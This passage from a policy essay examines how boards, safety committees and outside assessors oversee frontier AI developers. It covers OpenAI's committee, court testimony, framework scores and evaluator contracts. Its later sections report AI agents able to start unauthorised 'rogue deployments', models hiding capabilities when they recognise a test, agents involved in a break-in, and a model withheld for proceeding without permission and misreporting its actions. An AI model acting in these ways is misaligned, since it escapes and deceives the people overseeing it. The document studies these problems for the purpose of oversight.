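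The whistleblower provisions may do more for an overseer who depends on what staff tell her. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep their directors informed about the reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Outside assessors are not among the listed recipients, so an engineer who confides in an embedded assessor can't rely on this part of the law as one who writes to the Attorney General can. That omission looks significant after OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, which two of the dismissed staff linked to their contact with evaluators.

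### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has some of the strongest rights over deployment decisions in any published document. Those rights took their current form in a negotiation over OpenAI's October 2025 conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit would continue to control the company, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change. California Attorney General (2025) is a memorandum of understanding that sets out the terms the nonprofit and California agreed on. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

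Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC within the nonprofit and requires the nonprofit and the company to have a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The approval right is stronger than the power to require safeguards, because the company can't comply with it without telling the committee about a launch.

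It is less certain whether these terms cover internal deployment, because paragraph 11 mentions the "release" of models or systems, which might not include a model that only OpenAI's staff use. Paragraph 9 refers more broadly to "model development and deployment". The contract between the nonprofit and the company would have to settle the question, and the Attorney General is entitled to a copy.

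Under Paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This also supports the committee, because a director who votes for a costly delay can cite the rule to investors who complain.

The committee's right to information is weaker. Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors regularly get, along with anything else they get about safety. If executives keep a worrying test result from the directors, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle the chair to see it. It also covers only the chair, so the other members depend on him or on other rules for information. Stelling and colleagues record that OpenAI's safety framework also allows the SSC to require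 reports and information from the company's leadership as necessary. But the committee still has to know what to ask for, and neither document gives it direct access to logs.

Under paragraph 13, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people, research, models and tools it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. Few overseers have the final say over their own resources. But this right belongs to the nonprofit's board, so an SSC that wanted ten engineers for a month would have to persuade the board first. Most of that board may also be directors of the company, because paragraph 14 and the rule on the SSC's chair together require only two people to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

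The California Attorney General also has a supervisory role. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General's staff 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control, mission or voting structure, and it must pay for any experts the state hires to review the change. The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to give notice of new models or pay for experts to review them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

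Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its main formal right is to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic has disclosed that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has given the Trust a role in individual releases. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic committed to consulting the Trust about changes to the policy. Before deploying a model, it would also send the Trust its deployment decision, the report on the model's safeguards and any feedback. Stelling and colleagues scored this arrangement 75% as an additional oversight body, the highest among the developers they compared. The Trust had to be told before a release but could not block it. A trustee who objected could complain or help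 to replace directors, but replacing directors takes much longer than launching a model.

Version 2.2 also gave an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, duties that included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and overseeing the "allocation of sufficient resources". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks other people's. An officer who does both would be checking some of their own decisions.

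Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. Version 3 removed its promises to stop in certain circumstances even if competitors carried on, a change Anthropic explained at length in public. The trustees' right to elect directors is unaffected because it comes from the company's charter documents, not the policy. But a trustee who reads an alarming report can no longer hold the company to the old promise to stop.

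### Twelve safety frameworks compared

OpenAI and Anthropic are not typical. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The companies include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver.

They scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, one of which was governance. A score of 0% meant the company didn't mention a practice, 50% meant it covered the practice moderately but with important gaps, and 100% meant its coverage was exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all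 the scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. So most of these companies could promise much more without inventing new practices. The gap was narrower in risk analysis, where no company had good methods for the others to copy.

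Companies' scores differed most on oversight by a board committee. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%, OpenAI because its Safety and Security Committee can review and demand information and its board can reverse decisions. Anthropic scored 25% because its board receives reports but has no dedicated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues conclude that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board.

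Companies can keep this discretion even when their procedures are clear. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide on development and deployment, their best result on decision-making. A framework can specify which reports go to the chief executive, who still makes the choice. OpenAI scored 90% for its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but its framework lets leadership make decisions without the group's participation.

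Judging by the scores, boards would also struggle to get independent information. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, the department that checks on management and reports what it finds. One of them was OpenAI, which had one of the two highest scores for board oversight. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, its framework described plenty of formal authority but left out one of the usual ways to make information easier to get. All twelve companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

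The scores should be treated with care, partly because they measure promises. A company with good unpublished practices would do badly, and one that ignores its promises could do well. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying documentation, despite having committed to share its test results. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, at 21% to 20%, but the website AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which finished third. The team disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

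Companies weakened several commitments during the comparison. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough, as its tests and threat models developed. In the next version, it said that it may update them if it considers this necessary. It also allowed itself to take competitors' risks into account when deciding on a release. Neither company gave a clear reason. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, after the scoring, so its 34% describes a policy that no longer applies. Stelling and colleagues recommend a public change log with reasons, which would help outsiders see whether a change corrects a commitment or weakens it.

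### Who can enforce these rights

The table sets out what each text gives an overseer, and who can act if a company ignores it.

| Text | Logs and information | Money, staff and compute | Deployment decisions | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Systems must be able to log; provider and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months | "Necessary support" for the supervisor, no amount | Supervisor must be able to override and stop; deployer must suspend a risky system | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its remit, from December 2027 at the earliest |
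| AI Office powers in the Omnibus | Can demand information, inspect premises in the EU and order companies to retain data | "Adequate resources"; outside experts; recovery of some costs | Can restrict or withdraw systems; tests a few before sale | The AI Office, through fines and daily penalties, with review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | Information for those responsible for risk | Appropriate staff, money and computing power | Depends on the signatory's framework | The AI Office, under the Act's rules for general-purpose models |
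| California SB 53 | Published framework; summaries on internal use; protected reports by staff | None specified for overseers | Company must follow its own framework | Attorney General; employees in retaliation cases |
| OpenAI memorandum | SSC's chair sees what the company's board sees | Nonprofit's board decides what it reasonably needs from the company | SSC approves actions on safety and can halt releases | Attorney General and the nonprofit, in San Francisco Superior Court |
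| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | Trust receives reports before deployment | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources | Trust has no veto over releases | Mainly the Trust, through its choice of directors |
| Other developers' frameworks | Varies; internal audit rare | Rarely specified | Usually the chief executive | In California, the Attorney General under SB 53 if the developer is large enough |

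Few overseers in the table can enforce their own rights, though the AI Office and an employee who has suffered retaliation can. A hospital's safety officer would have to persuade a public authority to take up her case. The SSC is not a party to the memorandum that describes its powers, so if the company withheld information, the nonprofit or the Attorney General would have to pursue the dispute for it. The memorandum sets no deadline for resolving such a dispute, and most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board.

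Delay therefore matters even where the right is clear. A court might rule that the committee should have seen a test result only after customers have been using the model for months. An approval right avoids much of this problem, because the company can't lawfully launch while the dispute continues. A right to receive a report does so only if failure to deliver the report also blocks the launch. Of the texts in the table, only the OpenAI memorandum gives an overseer inside a developer a general right of approval, and its right to information is in a separate paragraph. A committee could link the two by refusing approval until it had seen the logs.

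## Boards and safety committees inside AI companies: testimony and records

Boards and safety committees meet in private, so outsiders seldom learn how they use the rights a charter gives them. A lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, made part of OpenAI's record public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission in order to make money. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Directors, executives and former staff testified, some in person and others in video depositions.

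Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May, when a nine-person jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and Bloomberg Law describes the core claims as untested. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding on the deadline (Fortune, 2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

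The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what witnesses said about the board. The witnesses risked prosecution for perjury if they lied, which makes their statements stronger evidence than interviews or leaks. But most of them had a personal interest in which account was believed. The former directors who criticised Altman had tried to remove him and lost their seats, and one former executive now runs a competing company. Those who defended OpenAI still hold posts there.

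### What the directors knew

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified by video that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her saying she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things".

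If Toner is right, the directors could not have stopped the launch, whatever powers they had. OpenAI first presented ChatGPT as a free research preview, so its executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. That would make the omission more innocent, but the executives would still have been deciding which launches the board heard about, and they would have misjudged the most important one in the company's history.

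Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board from 2018 to 2023, testified that Altman told the directors that three variants of a model had passed the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release, when only one had. Her allegation is more serious than Toner's complaint that the directors were told nothing, because false information removes an overseer's reason to ask further questions.

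McCauley also said in a video deposition that she had believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the board's concerns about Altman included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff.

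Altman's answers on the stand were general. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, and Altman replied that he was sure there had been times when he had not. He acknowledged hearing that people had called him a liar, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. These answers do not establish what he told the directors about ChatGPT or the three variants.

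Documents could settle both points. If Altman gave the board notice of ChatGPT, there should be an email or meeting minutes, and the Deployment Safety Board should have a dated record of each variant it approved. The directors would have been better protected if the safety board had sent its decisions directly to them, because they would not have had to rely on the chief executive's summary of a review of his own company's product.

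### Releases that went around the reviewers

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that executives below the board had also received wrong information. In her video deposition, she said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati now leads a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but her account is easier to test than a general complaint about honesty because OpenAI's lawyers would know what advice they gave.

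Molo similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer answered that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his testimony is evidence of what a good board would do but not that the conduct took place.

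Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and a co-defendant in the case, had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. A reviewer inside a developer may be unable to stop a partner that already has the model from releasing it. The same thing could happen today, because OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general task the SSC with reviewing safety practices at the company and its "controlled affiliates", and OpenAI does not control Microsoft. To prevent such a release, the committee would have to act earlier, when OpenAI hands the model over.

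Reviewers can also lose influence even when they are consulted. If the company has already set a launch date, a reviewer who finds a problem has to argue for a delay as well as a safeguard. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for the model GPT-4 Omni, and members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new test procedure to meet it, the Sun Journal reports, citing three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. This account is weaker evidence than the testimony because the sources weren't under oath and readers can't judge their motives, but the invitation can be checked.

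### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Shapira noted that month, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would make the work his main focus and that the company would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to it. The team did research and had no power over releases, so it was not an overseer in the strict sense. Its experience still shows how far a team can rely on a public promise of compute when administrators allocate the processors.

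The team never received that share, according to unnamed people who spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, and researchers who needed more between meetings could ask for "flex" capacity. The sources said senior staff routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune's questions.

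Fortune's sources did not give an exact share. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts it at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. This figure is second-hand, so it is a rough guide at best.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, did speak under his own name. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Quartz relays that Fortune's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage, though the effect on the research was similar either way. Some said the shortage got worse after Sutskever helped to remove Altman in November 2023, which could suggest retaliation. Another said the problems had begun earlier, which fits ordinary competition for scarce processors better.

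Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its researchers into the wider research organisation, saying it did not want to keep them apart from their colleagues. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that reasoning seriously but granted that critics had good grounds for doubt. Safety researchers who work alongside product teams may learn more and have more influence, but they lose their separate budget, so no one can check how much the company spends on their work.

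Later in 2024, Altman reaffirmed the pledge but worded it differently, committing at least 20% of computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety measures" could include filters on ChatGPT or routine tests before a launch, so OpenAI could keep this version of the pledge without giving any computing power to the research it had originally promised to support.

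OpenAI's original pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it promised 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units then, reserved 20 for the team and doubled its total every year, it would have 800 units after three years. The team's 20 units would be 2.5% of that total, whereas a pledge of 20% of current compute would have meant 160. An overseer negotiating a compute budget should ask what total the percentage refers to, who counts the processors, and what happens if a request is refused.

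### A board that could fire but not govern

In November 2023 the nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive. The directors' preparations show how little information they could get by ordinary means. Sutskever, also a director, testified that he had discussed Altman's conduct with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and that one or all of them then asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wrote a document that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

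The board had authority over the whole company, yet it depended on one executive's screenshots. It had no audit staff to verify them, and requesting records through the usual channels would have alerted the man it was investigating. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, had also compiled critical memos. Sutskever was therefore not alone in his view, although Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor.

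The dismissal lasted five days. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned after staff protested. McCauley testified that others had told the board about calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees that there had been "an evil coup", so her account is second-hand. New directors replaced her and Toner. Campbell testified that she worried because the new directors lacked the same experience in safety.

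The charter let the board remove the chief executive, but the board could not make the staff work for his successor. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, it had an action available but too little causal power. The directors' lack of information, which had hurt them before the decision, also hurt them afterwards. They had given the public almost no evidence, so employees and investors had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and accepting an accusation they could not examine.

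Another explanation is that the directors were wrong, or handled the matter badly, and that the staff corrected them. An inquiry by a law firm OpenAI hired might have settled this. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. According to Tech Brew's account of The New Yorker's findings, the inquiry produced no written report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the accusations or the conclusion.

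Whoever was right, dismissing a chief executive is a poor way to handle everyday oversight. It does nothing about a particular launch, and it puts the whole company at risk. The OpenAI board would have needed milder measures that it could use repeatedly, such as mandatory notice of each release, its own analyst, and the right to delay a single model until the company answered its questions.

### Two delays at the Safety and Security Committee

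Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee. In a November 2025 interview, he said the committee could request delays until the company had met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

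Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified under oath that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment of OpenAI by lawyers and policy staff at two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript. The group considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, so it had little reason to flatter the committee.

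This is the best available evidence that an overseer inside a frontier developer can delay a release. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because they suggest that models waited for the committee's review and that its members could make the company produce more data by withholding approval. If so, the right to approve releases partly makes up for a weak right to information.

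Kolter did not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A month's delay to a flagship model would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power than a week's delay to a minor update. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that inconvenienced them little. Kolter was describing his own committee's performance, and nobody outside OpenAI has published records that would confirm or contradict him.

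### Who works for the committee

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work on grants and general operations. In September the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

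Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, was asked in his testimony whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer is only limited evidence about oversight. Still, he described safety as the company's job, and he chairs the nonprofit board that would have to ask for oversight staff.

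OpenAI's nonprofit has the money to pay for oversight staff. At the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers stressed that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion and asked Schizer what part of its mission it could not afford. This was a good defence against the claim that the nonprofit had become poor, but it also makes the absence of visible oversight staff harder to explain.

The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced. For instance, company employees could prepare its papers under the unpublished agreement on the support the company must give the nonprofit. But employees who report to the executives would be reviewing their own managers' decisions.

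OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack. At 30 seconds each, reading them once would take nearly 600 hours, or about 150 hours for each of the committee's four members. Without analysts, the committee will depend on summaries from OpenAI, the company under investigation.

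It is also unclear what the committee knew beforehand. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a security test on 27 June and advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server, the company fixed it and resumed such tests on 7 July. There is no public account of whether anyone told the SSC about these decisions or earlier failures of containment. The dates of the committee's briefings would show whether it lacked notice or knew and misjudged the information when it let the tests continue. In the second case, more access would not have helped.

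### Commitments that outsiders cannot check

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments from its agreements with California and Delaware. It found the company compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight, where it saw no sign of a breach. Seven of the 20 commitments relate most closely to the overseers' access and independence.

| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | What is publicly known |
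|---|---|---|
| SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| SSC has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| SSC's chair observes the company's board | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains in the role |
| Company supplies staff and resources to the nonprofit | Potentially noncompliant | No visible oversight staff; agreement unpublished |
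| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several directors run firms that buy from OpenAI or have other ties to it |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Nobody named; due in late October 2026 |
| Company publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | No report yet; first one due soon |

The approval right, the committee's strongest power, shows the problem with a presumption because OpenAI has not disclosed which actions count as "relating to safety and security". The committee could have a veto over every internal test of a dangerous model or only over public launches.

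By September OpenAI had not appointed the second nonprofit-only director. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the nonprofit's board in July, but both also joined the company's board. They run Nubank and BNY, financial firms that are OpenAI customers. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors now also sit on the board of the company they oversee. A second nonprofit-only director would still leave them in the majority, but Kolter would no longer be the only director without a duty to the company.

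The annual report could answer several of these questions. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to state when and how the SSC used its authority, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and how much money, staff and technology the committee receives. Figures would be more useful than descriptions because readers could compare them from year to year. However, the agreements require the report to show progress on the mission, and OpenAI could fill it with descriptions of the nonprofit's grants.

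The assessment also criticises a change in OpenAI's safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework, which covers internal deployment and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Both documents remain in force, but the group behind the assessment believes OpenAI can be penalised under SB 53 only for breaching the new one, which makes the rules that give internal reviewers a fuller role harder to enforce.

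The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not reflect the SSC's current powers. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached the "critical" danger level, but it designated its model Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having done so. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework and that it had paused some of Astra's training and tests. The pause shows that OpenAI can slow down, but an overseer can hardly object that a safeguard falls short of a standard the company has not yet written.

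### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was more capable than its predecessors at long tasks without human help. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, however, it was less honest about its own actions and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

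The company had planned the release for October and announced its decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The timing suggests the decision had a commercial cost. It also came after a summer of incidents and public calls for caution, when a release that went wrong would have been more damaging than usual.

The SSC appears in neither account. Only the company executive explained the decision in public, and the committee may have required it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. An executive who stops an unsafe product is doing a good job, but this is self-restraint, which lasts only as long as the executives want it to. Counting the case as successful oversight would require knowing whether the committee could have blocked the release if Jain's team had wanted to go ahead.

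### Anthropic's Trust and other developers

Musk's lawsuit exposed the records of only one developer, OpenAI. As a result, OpenAI's failures and its committee's two delays are better documented than similar events at its competitors. This difference in documentation does not show that OpenAI's overseers have more or less access than those at other companies.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its right to elect directors. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the company's board. The appointment does not show whether the trustees closely read the reports on new models that Anthropic had promised them, or whether they raised any objections in private.

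Few of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared describe a committee, so at most other developers an outsider would first have to establish that one exists. Developers could make these committees easier to judge, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing the dates when the overseers received the documents for each model, when they gave their answer, and when the model launched.

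## Outside assessors inside AI companies: their terms of access

No charter entitles outside assessors to a developer's records, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised independent assessments, but the accord doesn't specify how to conduct them. What an assessor can do therefore depends on its contract with the developer. Developers and assessors have published summaries of several of these contracts, so outsiders can compare the terms more easily than they can follow a board's meetings.

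METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, is a party to most of the larger agreements. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests done in partnership with developers since 2023. Most covered a single model around the time of its release. For instance, OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-5 for deception, long autonomous work and hacking skills to supplement its own tests. In 2026, assessors also began to examine how companies use their models internally.

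### Three levels of access

A scale proposed in January 2026 helps to compare what assessors get. It combines access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The assessor sends prompts and reads the answers, like a customer.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The assessor sees part of what lies behind the answers, such as the model's unedited reasoning.
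- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The assessor can examine the model's weights and internal computations.

A model that fails a test of hacking skills may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and held back. With AL1 access, an assessor sees the same wrong answer in both cases. With AL2, she can check whether the model's reasoning mentions a test, and with AL3 she can also look inside the model for signs that it recognised the test without saying so. Apollo Research argues for deeper access, including white-box access, because a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use could appear harmless until its release.

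According to the proposal, AL2 might suit releases with significant jumps in capability. AL3 probably gives the most accurate results, and might suit larger jumps or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the assessment. But even an assessor with AL3 access may lack permission to question the engineers or publish the findings.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

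METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones in February and March 2026, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report about all four. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its work for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

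Under the pilot's weaker terms, a company could leave for any reason until it had approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and left. Companies that expect embarrassing results have the most reason to leave silently, so over several rounds this rule could make the industry look safer than it is.

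Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without an explicit note.

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot. This was one reason for the silent exit, and it led METR to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step forward.

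Leaving out a claim it can't defend is good practice for any report. Avoiding comparisons harms the public more, because customers and legislators who don't know which company monitors its agents worst can't press that company to improve. The companies didn't have to threaten METR to get these concessions, because METR wanted them to take part again and so had reason to avoid every dispute, much as the overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model had reason to avoid delay.

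### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the companies' private talks, who said that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

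According to these sources, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that people working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. One source said the parties had discussed having employees watch the assessors and barring assessors from working at two developers at once.

Reuters also saw a type of contract that developers already use with evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely include such clauses in supplier contracts. An assessor's freedom to publish depends heavily on how the contract defines "confidential". If the word covers everything that isn't public, she needs consent to publish nearly everything she learns on site.

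Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. However, Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

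These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. Anthropic's answer was about "current conversations", and one source agreed that the company's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company can still have considerable influence over a report if it can remove the evidence for a finding.

Evaluators had already published their own minimum conditions in a September letter, which calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without common standards, laboratories can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. For example, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated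 the Hugging Face break-in, they disclosed that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can use company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

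Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work in its report.

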